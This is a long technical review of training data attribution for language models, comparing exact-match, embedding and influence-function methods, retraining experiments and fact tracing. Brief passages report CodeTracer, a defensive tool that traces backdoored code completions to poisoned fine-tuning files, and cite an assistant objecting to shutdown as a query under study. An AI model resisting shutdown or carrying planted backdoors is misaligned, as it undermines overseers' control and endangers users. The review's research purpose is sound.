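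They compared OLMoTrace with their own two-stage method. The first stage is an embedding search, which looks for similar rather than identical text. A neural network converts each snippet into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and is trained to place a fragment's vector close to that of the snippet it came from. The software retrieves the 100 snippets whose vectors are closest to the fragment's. The second stage ranks these by how many short character strings they share with the fragment. Changing one name alters only a few of these strings.

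| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | Embedding search alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.261 | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| 15 | 0.314 | 0.219 | 0.350 |
| 30 | 0.392 | 0.538 | 0.689 |
| 60 | 0.443 | 0.812 | 0.896 |
| 120 | 0.534 | 0.905 | 0.954 |
| 240 | 0.591 | 0.962 | 0.982 |
| 480 | 0.673 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

OLMoTrace was the best method at 7 tokens and slightly behind the two-stage method at 15. From 30 tokens up, it was 30 to 45 points behind on a 100-point scale. Its score still rose with length, but much more slowly. Gurioli and colleagues explain that each new name breaks the matching span. A 7-token fragment contains about two names and often has none replaced. A 60-token fragment contains about 16, so the replacements split it into short pieces that also appear in many other snippets.

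The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the scores for the other two methods seem to come from a test in which only half the fragments had new names. This probably explains little of the gap, since the two-stage method's average score fell by only four points when Gurioli and colleagues raised the probability of replacing a repeated word from 10% to 60%. A bigger problem is that they give no OLMoTrace scores for unchanged code. Some of OLMoTrace's losses may come from its filter, which keeps only three spans from a 60-token fragment, or from choosing ten documents per span at random.

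Gurioli and colleagues left out heavier rewriting, in which a model changes statements or solves the same problem with different code. They argue that such code may be a transformation of one source or a generalisation from many, so nobody can identify the correct source. Common facts raise the same problem. Thousands of web pages probably mention that Munich is in Germany, and if a model states this in different words, no single page needs to be the source.

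### What embedding search loses

In principle, embedding search could handle paraphrase and translation, since a suitable encoder can place sentences with the same meaning close together whatever their wording or language. The code results support this only indirectly. The encoder had also trained on fragments with random replacement names, so the test changed the code in a way the encoder had already learned to handle.

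Embedding search does badly on short phrases. It scored 0.055 on 7-token phrases, about a fifth of OLMoTrace's score. A few words contain little information about the document around them, and a single vector has to represent everything in a long document.

An embedding search also lacks the certainty of an exact search. A suffix array shows whether a phrase occurs in the corpus and how often. An embedding search always returns the nearest documents, even if the corpus contains nothing relevant, and the user has to decide whether they are close enough. Gurioli and colleagues asked a language model to rate wrong results from their two-stage method on a scale from 1, for unrelated code, to 5, for code clearly derived from the snippet. The wrong results averaged 1.4 for the shortest fragments and 2.6 for the longest, while the true sources averaged 3.5 to 4.9. A user could probably reject many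 of the wrong results, but judging similarity is harder than seeing that two passages contain the same words.

Gurioli and colleagues estimate that a search among billions of vectors would still take less than a second, but they measured accuracy on no more than 100,000 snippets. As with TRAK, accuracy could fall sharply on a larger collection.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) reports a test of CodeTracer, a system from two American universities, on a larger collection. CodeTracer starts from harmful code that a model wrote because someone had planted bad examples in its training data. A language model summarises the unsafe behaviour, leaving out details such as variable names. An embedding search then finds 500 similar files, and the language model checks which contain the same flaw. The system missed less than 3% of the planted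 examples among more than a million files and remained accurate with eight million. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost about a third of a dollar.

Removing the files that CodeTracer identified reduced the success rate of the attacks to nearly zero. Removal tests whether the files had an effect, which text similarity alone does not. But these files had been planted in a fine-tuning dataset and contained the same flaw as the model's output. In a pretraining corpus, the same unsafe patterns also occur in much ordinary code, so finding a similar file would be much weaker evidence of the cause.

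## The case for changing the data and training again

Some researchers want every causal claim to pass the kind of removal test that CodeTracer's developers ran. They treat an influence score or a matching passage as a hypothesis, then test it by removing, adding or editing data, training again and comparing the two models.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rewriting History* that such a comparison can identify a property of the data as a cause of a behaviour if changing only that property changes the behaviour. The property need not be the only cause, and the behaviour need not disappear.

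### Datamodels

The most thorough version of this approach predicts the outcome of training from nothing but the list of examples in the training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, drew a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained a classifier on it from scratch, and recorded its margin on a test image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They did this 300,000 times and then fitted a linear regression for each test image:

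predicted margin = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over the training images i in the subset

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of training image i. The regression also penalises large weights, on the assumption that most training images don't matter for any one prediction. Without the penalty, a fit to all 300,000 runs predicted worse than a penalised fit to 10,000.

An invented example with two documents, A and B, shows what a weight measures. The output is the probability that a model answers "Germany".

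| Documents in the subset | Measured probability | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| B only | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The fit gives A a weight of 0.20 and B a weight of 0.15. A's weight is its effect averaged over subsets with and without B. For a model trained on both documents, removing A lowers the probability by only 0.10, because B contains most of the same information. The sum of the weights does correctly predict that removing both documents lowers the probability by 0.35.

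Predicted and measured margins had a correlation above 0.99 on new random subsets. The correlation was 0.96 in a harder test, which removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images chosen because they seemed important to a particular test image. For about half of a sample of 300 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen this way was enough to make the classifier wrong.

A datamodel's predictions are averages over many training runs, so it describes a training procedure rather than one finished model. It also depends on the subset size. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the work with subsets of 10%, 20% and 75% of the training data and found that the datamodels from each size predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others.

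### Filtering a corpus

Language model researchers usually test one hypothesis at a time, which takes far fewer training runs. They pick a property, such as a grammatical construction, remove every sentence that has it, train a new model on the rest, and test whether the new model still has the related ability. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls this filtered corpus training.

Sindlinger and colleagues set explicit conditions for the comparison. For reflexive pronouns, one test pair is "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The model trained on the full corpus must give the correct sentence a higher probability than every incorrect version, and the model trained without reflexives must fail to do so for at least one. If both hold, the ability came from the removed sentences. The design works only if a filter can recognise the property and particular sentences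 carry it, so it suits a closed set of words better than a broad skill. They filtered up to 5.6 billion tokens, where earlier studies of this kind had used around 100 million or fewer, and then used the split to test influence functions.

Filtering a corpus also shrinks it, so a fair comparison needs a control that removes the same amount of text at random. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) included one in an experiment on further pretraining in Persian. Random removal left the model's accuracy on facts almost unchanged, so the researchers could attribute the drop they saw after filtering to the missing evidence.

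### What filters leave behind

Filtering a construction out of the training data often has little effect. In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, the impact on grammatical judgements was quite low. The usual explanation is that models generalise from indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the construction but still provide information about it. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Oba and colleagues that casts doubt on this explanation, because its models learned how to use made-up words from direct examples but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

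Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences that filters miss. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each, they ranked the corpus with influence functions, set aside every sentence the filter caught, and took the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained without those sentences, keeping the starting parameters and data order the same.

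Removing the set of sentences for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon more than removing 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency did. This held for every phenomenon in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points and a range of 3 to 44. The effect was also fairly specific, since removing the set for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

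In the five cases where the filter caught enough sentences to compare, removing 60,000 of them did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. This suggests that a model can keep an ability after filtering because the filter removed the obvious evidence and left the more useful evidence. But some of the "indirect" sentences may be fairly direct, because the filters for plurals, passives and agreement between determiners and nouns removed the construction only when it used words from the test.

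Models can also learn facts that a filter was meant to remove. In the Persian experiment, the model still got many facts right after researchers removed every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact, possibly because it had learned them in English. Removing every mention of the subject worked much better. A filter doesn't have to be perfect, though. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaced the names in a pretraining corpus with anonymous labels and missed 10% to 13% of them, but the resulting models still answered factual questions at close to chance when they had no source text to consult.

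Adding text to a corpus avoids the problem of finding every passage that would have to be removed. *Hubble* (2025) describes pairs of language models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. One model of each pair trained on an ordinary corpus of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and the other on the same corpus with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted at random. Any difference in how well the two models reproduce an inserted passage is an effect of the insertion. These experiments are much closer in scale to real pretraining than the filtering studies, but they measure the effect of new text and can't identify the source of an existing model's output.

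### Why one retraining settles little

Training runs differ at random, so the leave-one-out effect is an average over many runs, and measuring it can take a very large number of them. Suppose the probability of "Germany" varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing one document lowers it by 0.001 on average. Even with 3,200 runs with the document and 3,200 without it, the standard error of the difference is 0.0005, half the size of the effect.

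Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that researchers should make this randomness part of the definition. A corpus doesn't determine a model. It determines a probability distribution over models, and each training run is one draw from it. A document's influence is then the difference between the distribution with the document and the distribution without it, and there are several ways to measure that:

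- the change in the mean output
- the change in the variance of the output between runs
- the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other

The examples that most affect a model's average prediction can differ from those that most affect how much its predictions vary between training runs. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A developer who wants consistent behaviour would care about the second point, and a method that measures only averages would miss it. The linear datamodeling score is one such method, because it ranks subsets by their mean effect.

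Bae and colleagues found near-zero correlations between influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch. Mlodozeniec and colleagues say that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", because an estimate can be right about the distribution of retrained models and still fail to predict one of them.

They also prove that exact differentiation through the training steps approaches the influence function formula as a run gets longer. The proof allows the loss to have more than one minimum, but assumes that the learning rate decays and that training settles into some minimum. In their test on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training. All their networks were small, and none was a language model.

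### Documents that hide one another

More runs reduce the noise, but they don't help with redundancy. If the corpus of 1, 2 and 6 instead contained 1,000 copies of each number, the trained parameter would still be the mean, 3.

| What is removed | Change in the parameter |
|---|---|
| One copy of 6 | −0.001 |
| Sum of 1,000 such single effects | −1.0 |
| All 1,000 copies of 6 | −1.5 |

The effect of removing each 6 alone is exact, but these effects add up to only two thirds of the effect of removing the 6s together. After the first few hundred removals, each remaining 6 is a larger share of a smaller corpus, so removing it has a larger effect.

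In a language model the gap could be much wider. If any 10 of 1,000 web pages are enough to teach a fact, removing any one page has no effect, so the individual effects add up to zero, even though removing all the pages would remove the fact. A researcher who tested the pages one at a time would correctly conclude that no single page made a difference, but would miss that the pages together taught the model the fact.

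### Shrinking effects in image models

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how the effect of a single unit of training data changes with the size of the training set. A unit was one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They define the counterfactual radius of a generated image as the most it could change if any one unit had been missing from the training data.

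Retraining once per unit was infeasible, so they built models from separately trained components and averaged the components' outputs. Each unit had a unique code of zeros and ones, with the same number of ones in every code, and a component trained on the unit only if the matching digit was 1. Dropping every component that trained on a unit removes that unit's influence completely. Because no two units share a code, at least one remaining component has trained on each of the other units. Twenty components allow 184,756 different codes, more than enough for their largest training set.

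Across 24 such models, trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius shrank steadily as the training set grew, and this also held for people and for artists. To test whether this was only because one item is a smaller share of a larger set, Dai and Gifford split a set of handwritten digits into 96 groups, so that each removal took out the same proportion at every size. The radius still shrank. They also trained 1,280 ordinary models, each with one image left out, and saw the same pattern, though only between training sets of 256 and 1,024 images.

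They suspect redundancy is the cause. Larger collections repeat the same features in many images, so no single image is necessary. If so, the effect should also appear with text, because redundancy is a property of the data rather than the type of model, and web text is highly repetitive. The closest evidence from language models is consistent with this. In the *Hubble* experiments, a password that appeared once in a smaller corpus was memorised better than the same password in a larger one.

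The stronger conclusion, that outputs have no traceable source, doesn't carry over so easily to text models. They answer questions about rare facts, which may have only a few supporting sentences in the corpus. When a model recites a password inserted into its training data, that output has a very clear source. Earlier research found that even image models trained on about a billion images produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million.

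The result also covers only one unit at a time, which matters when attribution is used to pay authors. No single artist's work may be necessary for a picture, just as no single 6 is necessary for the mean, even if the artists as a group may account for nearly everything in it. Payments based on leave-one-out effects would then give each artist almost nothing.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

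How researchers change the data matters as much as which data they change. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, where each example is an instruction and a response. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the examples by their estimated effect on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced the responses and kept the instructions. They used the same data order in every run and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples.

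In four open-weight models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, deleting or doubling training examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting them changed the behaviour strongly in both directions, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Without any change to the data, that model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a higher score is safer.

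| Change | Examples estimated to support refusal most | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that should support refusal lowered the score, and deleting them did less harm than deleting random examples. Encouraging refusal produced a small gain here, but the model did worse on a test of whether it wrongly refuses harmless requests.

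Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that influence functions can find useful places to intervene even when reweighting shows no effect, but this isn't evidence that the original examples caused the original behaviour. Deleting an example leaves thousands of similar ones in place, while rewriting it also adds a new signal that contradicts them. In the corpus of 3,000 numbers, changing one 6 to 0 moves the mean twice as far as deleting it. The image classifiers behaved similarly. For half of the test images, Ilyas and colleagues needed to remove nearly 200 training images to change the prediction, but mislabelling 35 was enough.

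The experiment also has no direct counterpart in pretraining, where most documents have no response to replace.

### The price of an experiment

Ilyas and colleagues could train 300,000 classifiers because each one took 17 seconds on a single graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could finish in about a week. A large language model takes weeks to train once, so these studies use small language models or make only a handful of changes to the data. A small model may depend on individual documents in a way that a large one doesn't.

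Nadkarni and colleagues reduce the compute by repeating only part of a run. They choose test questions that a model gets right at some checkpoint, find the related documents it saw since the previous checkpoint, edit them, and retrain over that interval alone. This needs the saved optimizer state and the exact data, and it cannot measure the effects of documents from before the interval, because those effects are already in the starting parameters. Editing out documents that mention both halves of a fact reduced fact learning but did not stop it.

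Matlin and colleagues point out that a change to the data can have the intended effect even if the explanation that suggested it is wrong, because the removed documents may share another property that nobody checked.

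## Can the estimates be checked when the full model cannot be retrained?

Researchers can't retrain a full-sized language model to check an attribution score, so they use substitute tests that need less compute. Each test measures something easier to determine than the effect of removing a document, so a method can pass and still be wrong about that effect.

### Correlation with the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues tested their EK-FAC scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which gives one document extra weight while penalising movement away from the finished model. For each of 500 random training examples, they computed an influence score and used further optimisation to find the change the PBRF predicts. They correlated the two sets of numbers and averaged the correlations over 10 repetitions with different test examples.

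On small tabular datasets and three image datasets, EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, a slower iterative method, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. Grosse and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested five queries on a language model with 810 million parameters.

The language model result has a narrow scope. The largest model Grosse and colleagues studied had 52 billion parameters, 64 times as many as the small model, and different kinds of text influenced it. For a query in which an assistant objects to being shut down, the small model's top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were unrelated in meaning, while the large model's top sequences were related in meaning. Grosse and colleagues also could not be sure of solving the PBRF accurately for large models, so they approximated it with many optimisation steps.

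Another weakness is that the examples are sampled at random. A sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including even one example from the top 0.01% of the corpus. A high correlation therefore shows that the scores are right for typical documents, but people who use attribution look at the few top-ranked ones.

### The tail-patch score

Chang and colleagues measured the effect of adding a document instead of removing one. They took one training step on a single retrieved passage, starting from the final checkpoint and using the pretraining settings, and recorded how much the probability of the query's completion changed. They averaged this change, which they call the tail-patch score, over the top 10 passages for each query and over 5,415 factual queries.

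A negative average, like the one TRAK got on 19.6 million sentences, is a bad sign because training on the supposed causes of an answer should not make the answer less likely. A positive average is weaker evidence because it shows what the model can still learn from a passage, not what it learned from that passage during pretraining.

In the corpus of 1, 2 and 6, training ends at θ = 3. Suppose the query is 4 and the learning rate is 0.1. One step on 6 moves θ to 3.3 and lowers the query's loss from 0.5 to 0.245. One step on 9 instead moves θ to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 0.08, so 9 gets a higher tail-patch score than 6 although it was never in the corpus. Similarly, a newly written sentence stating that Munich is in Germany could have a high tail-patch score.

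The opposite error is also possible. A passage that the model has learned thoroughly has a small gradient and a tail-patch score near zero, even if the model could not produce the fact without having trained on that passage.

The test also gives gradient methods an advantage. After one small step on document z, the change in the completion's log-probability f is approximately

−η ∇f(θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

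TrackStar computes its scores from these same two gradients, at the same parameters. It had the best tail-patch scores of the methods Chang and colleagues compared, but this may be partly because the method and the test rely on the same approximation.

### Linear datamodeling scores on small models

Researchers can retrain small models, and they mostly use the linear datamodeling score to check estimates on them. Quirke and colleagues measured a score of 0.257 for EK-FAC on GPT-2. If predicted and measured effects are roughly normally distributed, this means that EK-FAC correctly predicts which of two random training subsets will do better on a query about 59% of the time. TrackStar's score of 0.184 corresponds to about 56%, and guessing to 50%. Random differences between training runs lower the scores, so even a perfect method would score below 1.

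A good score wouldn't show that the method can identify individual sources. Suppose a method rates every document about classical music highly but ranks those documents in random order. For a query about an orchestra, a random half of the corpus with more music documents will probably do better than one with fewer. The method would therefore predict the order of the subsets better than chance without identifying which document the answer came from.

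### Planted data and DATE-LM

Estimates can be checked against planted data, such as the invented facts that Yu and colleagues taught a model, because the right documents are known. Besides the made-up functions described earlier, they invented rules that send objects such as vehicles to a named queue depending on one attribute, like whether the vehicle has stalled. The test questions used new wording and new combinations of attributes, so the model had to apply the rule. No gradient method found more than 32% of the right documents.

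BM25 did well on both tasks because the invented names and the attribute words identified the right documents. A method can therefore pass this kind of test by matching words, without using any information about the model.

A method can also fail the test even when it correctly identifies the documents the model learned from. If 50 documents state a fact and the model learned it from 10 of them, a method that ranks only those 10 highly would find 20% of the "right" documents, because the test counts all 50 as sources.

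Results also depend on how the benchmark is built. Yu and colleagues point out that BM25 beat influence functions in some fact-tracing tests, including the one by Chang and colleagues, but lost to them in DATE-LM, a benchmark that Jiao, Pan and colleagues released in 2025. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) reports that DATE-LM's fact-tracing data contains documents altered to make attribution harder. This may explain why BM25, which matches words, did worse there, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, so Yu and colleagues changed one property at a time.

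### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove what a model learned from chosen documents. To check an attribution, a researcher can unlearn the top-ranked documents and see whether the output disappears. This takes far less compute than retraining and can be done on the full-sized model.

But unlearning a document can remove an output even if the document was not its source. The simplest version takes training steps in reverse, which raises the loss on the chosen documents. Reverse steps on a newly written sentence about Munich would also make "Germany" less likely, although the model never saw that sentence in pretraining. A researcher would need to compare the result with the effect of unlearning other documents with similar wording.

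Unlearning can also damage related knowledge. In the corpus of 1, 2 and 6, retraining without 6 would lower θ from 3 to 1.5. One reverse step on 6 at a learning rate of 0.5 happens to give the same result. A second reverse step moves θ to −0.75, below every number in the corpus, and raises the loss on 2 to 3.78, whereas retraining would have lowered it from 0.5 to 0.125. If a language model stops saying that Munich is in Germany but also stops saying that Hamburg is, we learn little from the lost answer about which documents produced it.

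Suppressed behaviour can also return. For example, a model might compute its answer by multiplying a stored value, 6, by a switch that is set to 1. Unlearning could remove the answer by setting the switch to 0. Later training on something else might set it back to 1, and the answer would return without further training on the documents. A model trained from scratch without those documents would never have stored the 6. Briefly fine-tuning the model on unrelated text and asking the question again can reveal this problem, but the answer could still be hidden even if it does not return.

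### A controlled test with grammar

Sindlinger and colleagues used their filtered corpora to test influence scores. They worked with GPT-2-style models of 125 million parameters, trained on 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens, and models of 356 million parameters, trained on 5.6 billion tokens. For each amount of text, they filtered out one of four constructions at a time:

- Existential "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
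- Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself".
- Wh-islands, which limit how question words can move, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items, which usually need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore".

They kept only the sentence pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each pair, they scored 5 million training sentences in which the construction was as common as in the full corpus. The score was a sentence's influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. They then measured the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the construction.

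They tested TrackStar and K-FAC alongside GradSim, which compares compressed gradients without correcting for curvature. These are the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, where guessing would give an accuracy of 50%:

| Construction | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Pairs kept | GradSim, top ten | TrackStar, top ten | K-FAC, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
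| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions and was the most consistent method overall, although TrackStar did slightly better on facts, where all the methods did fairly poorly. BM25 did as well as K-FAC on wh-islands but worse on existential "there" and negative polarity items. It found reflexives perfectly, which is unsurprising because words such as "himself" identify them.

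Most of the other sentences in K-FAC's top ten contained part of the construction or something related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a typical example would be "The boy hurt his knee". For negative polarity items, some sentences contained only a negation and others only a word like "anymore". The mix depended on the construction and the amount of training text. For reflexives, K-FAC retrieved the construction itself more often for models trained on less text, while the larger models seemed to draw more on related sentences.

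The 30% for reflexives may therefore understate how well K-FAC works. If "The boy hurt his knee" helps a model learn reflexives, the test should not count it as an error when K-FAC ranks it highly. This is plausible because removing indirect evidence of this kind damaged the model's grammar in Dai and colleagues' retraining experiment. Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove the sentences they retrieved, so they can't tell which ones mattered.

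The figures may also be too favourable. The ranking requires an incorrect version of the sentence, which a user tracing an ordinary output doesn't have. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for existential "there" and wh-islands, but not for reflexives or negative polarity items. For reflexives and wh-islands, the ten highest-ranked sentences were only slightly more likely to contain the construction when the answer depended on the removed sentences than when it did not. The scores may therefore partly reflect resemblance to the query rather than a causal effect.

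The exact percentages also depend on how the pairs are chosen. Choosing them by average probability per token, instead of total probability, raised K-FAC's result for reflexives to 46% and lowered its result for negative polarity items to 28%, with only eight pairs left. The order of the methods did not change. The models were also trained with only one random seed for each amount of text.

Sentences with the construction still scored higher on average than other sentences for most combinations of construction, method and corpus size. The exceptions were GradSim on negative polarity items, and both GradSim and K-FAC on reflexives.

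### Agreement between methods

If methods built on different assumptions ranked the same documents highly, that would be some evidence that the rankings are right. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods in four groups, based on gradients, the model's internal states, external embedding models and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

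Three tests measure how closely the methods agree. The first compares which documents each method represents as similar to each other, and the second correlates the methods' full rankings. The third checks whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents another method will rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

Methods within a group usually represented documents in similar ways, but their full rankings agreed only moderately. Agreement between groups was low. Pairwise predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only within a group, and between groups their accuracy exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings. The rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated. These patterns changed little across base models.

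The methods disagree partly because many of the documents contain repeated instructions and prompt templates, which BM25 often matched. Gradient and embedding methods more often grouped examples by the type of task or response, even when the examples shared few words.

Earlier studies had found that methods from different groups perform about equally well on practical tasks. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this is because the methods agree on which of two documents is more important, even when their full rankings differ. Their results support this for methods within the same group, but pairwise agreement between groups is too weak to explain much. They did not measure performance on practical tasks, so the explanation remains untested.

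Agreement between methods would not prove accuracy, because methods that use the same gradients share the errors in those gradients. Disagreement can also have little effect on which kinds of sentences rank highest. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of computing K-FAC and EK-FAC scores, using 16 sentence pairs for each construction. Rankings from EK-FAC and K-FAC had a correlation of at least 0.97 when the other steps were the same. Switching to Grosse and colleagues' method of batching and compressing queries lowered the correlation with the other versions to between 0.20 and 0.75. Yet the share of top-ten sentences with the right construction was never more than six percentage points below that of the best version.

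### Good enough, or untested at scale

One interpretation of this evidence is that the estimates are good enough in aggregate to show a developer what kinds of text support a behaviour. K-FAC finds the right kind of sentence far more often than simpler gradient methods do, most of its apparent mistakes are related to the query, and removing the sentences that influence functions rank highly changes what small models learn.

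The other interpretation is that nobody has tested the estimates at the scale where people most want to use them. The largest corpus in the grammar test had 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the mix used to train Olmo 3, and the largest model had about a ninetieth as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Methods can fail at larger scales, as TRAK did when the number of candidate sentences rose from 300 to 19.6 million.

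Both interpretations can be right because they concern different claims. The evidence supports cautious statements about types of text, but not the claim that one particular document caused a large model's answer.

A retraining experiment at several sizes could show whether the small-scale results carry over. Developers could train models of several hundred million to several billion parameters on the same open corpus, choose 500 queries, and find the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each. They would then divide the queries into two groups and, for each group, train a model without that group's documents. This would let them compare, for every query, a model that lost its documents with one that lost a similar number chosen for other queries. All 500,000 documents together would make up less than 0.1% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, so removing them should hardly change the models' general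 abilities.

The experiment would need a comparison with BM25's top-ranked documents, to separate influence from similar wording. Testing both methods with three model sizes and three random seeds would take 36 training runs. If removing the influence method's documents does more damage than removing BM25's at every size, researchers would have good reason to trust the method on larger models. If the difference shrinks as the models grow, success on small models is a poor guide to how the method performs on larger ones. If removing neither set has much effect, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with more documents removed for each query, because the rest of the corpus may contain enough copies of the same information to hide the effect.

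## Does the document that states a fact teach the model the fact?

Influence scores are easy to inspect for facts, because a reader can see whether a passage states the fact. If a model learned that Munich is in Germany from documents that say so, an influence method should rank those documents first. Gradient methods often don't. Either the methods miss the documents that taught the model the fact, or models learn facts partly from text that never states them.

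### Early evidence

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Akyürek's team fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on template sentences stating facts it had not already learned. BM25 then found the supporting sentences better than TracIn or a text-embedding search.

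In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted documents instead of ranking them. They found that accuracy on factual questions correlates strongly with the number of pretraining documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. Such a shared mention is called a co-occurrence.

The correlation doesn't show that the model learned the fact from the co-occurrences, because famous places and people also appear in many documents that don't mention the fact. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model from scratch after removing every document that contained a co-occurrence for a chosen set of questions. According to Nadkarni and colleagues, this removed 30% of the corpus, and removing so much text can also change word frequencies and the mix of subjects.

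### Stating a fact and raising its probability

Chang and colleagues separately measured two properties that Akyürek's test had combined. For each of 5,415 factual queries, they checked whether a method found passages that state the fact, and used the tail-patch score to measure whether training on the method's top ten passages made the right answer more likely.

They trained their 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4. The queries were prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", covering 97 kinds of relation. On the full set of prompts, the model answered correctly 32.4% of the time, compared with 28.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 16.3% for a 154-million-parameter model. For the test, they balanced rare and common facts and limited the number that every model got wrong.

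The experiments tested BM25, TRAK, TrackStar (which compares compressed and normalised gradients) and Gecko (a text embedding model). The first search covered 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. The second covered all 365 million passages in C4, which have no such labels, so a language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. A manual check of 100 accepted and 100 rejected passages found that the model had misjudged 13% of the accepted ones and 11% of the rejected ones.

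| Candidates and method | Mean reciprocal rank | Queries with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia: Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| Wikipedia: TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| Wikipedia: TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| Wikipedia: all sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | +0.52% |
| C4: BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
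| C4: Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| C4: TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than twice as much. Even the labelled sentences had less effect than the passages TrackStar retrieved. Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages supporting an answer are often not the ones that most affect the model.

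That is true of the finished model, but it is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the tail-patch score favours gradient methods and is low for passages the model has already learned. TrackStar also picks the ten highest-scoring sentences out of 19.6 million, while the labelled sentences all count towards the average, however small their effect.

Another problem is that the table's scores come from tracing the correct answer for all 5,415 queries, including the 1,592 (29%) that the 8-billion-parameter model answered wrongly. When the model doesn't know a fact, no document taught it that fact, so a ranking full of loosely related passages may be accurate.

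### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues classified TrackStar's top ten C4 passages by their relation to the query. For facts with 100 to 1,000 co-occurrences in C4, close to 40% of the passages stated the fact, and about another 40% contained at least part of one entity's name. Across all queries, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer.

Many passages that don't state the fact could still help the model guess it. A passage that mentions New York may make the model more likely to answer "New York" to any question about a city. For the prompt "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of:", the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model hasn't learned about the person and relies on an association between names and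 nationalities. Other passages give a fact from which a reader could guess the answer. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, which is Dutch, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam.

Some passages were irrelevant. For the city where Cadillac was formed, the top result was a description of a podcast about games and comics.

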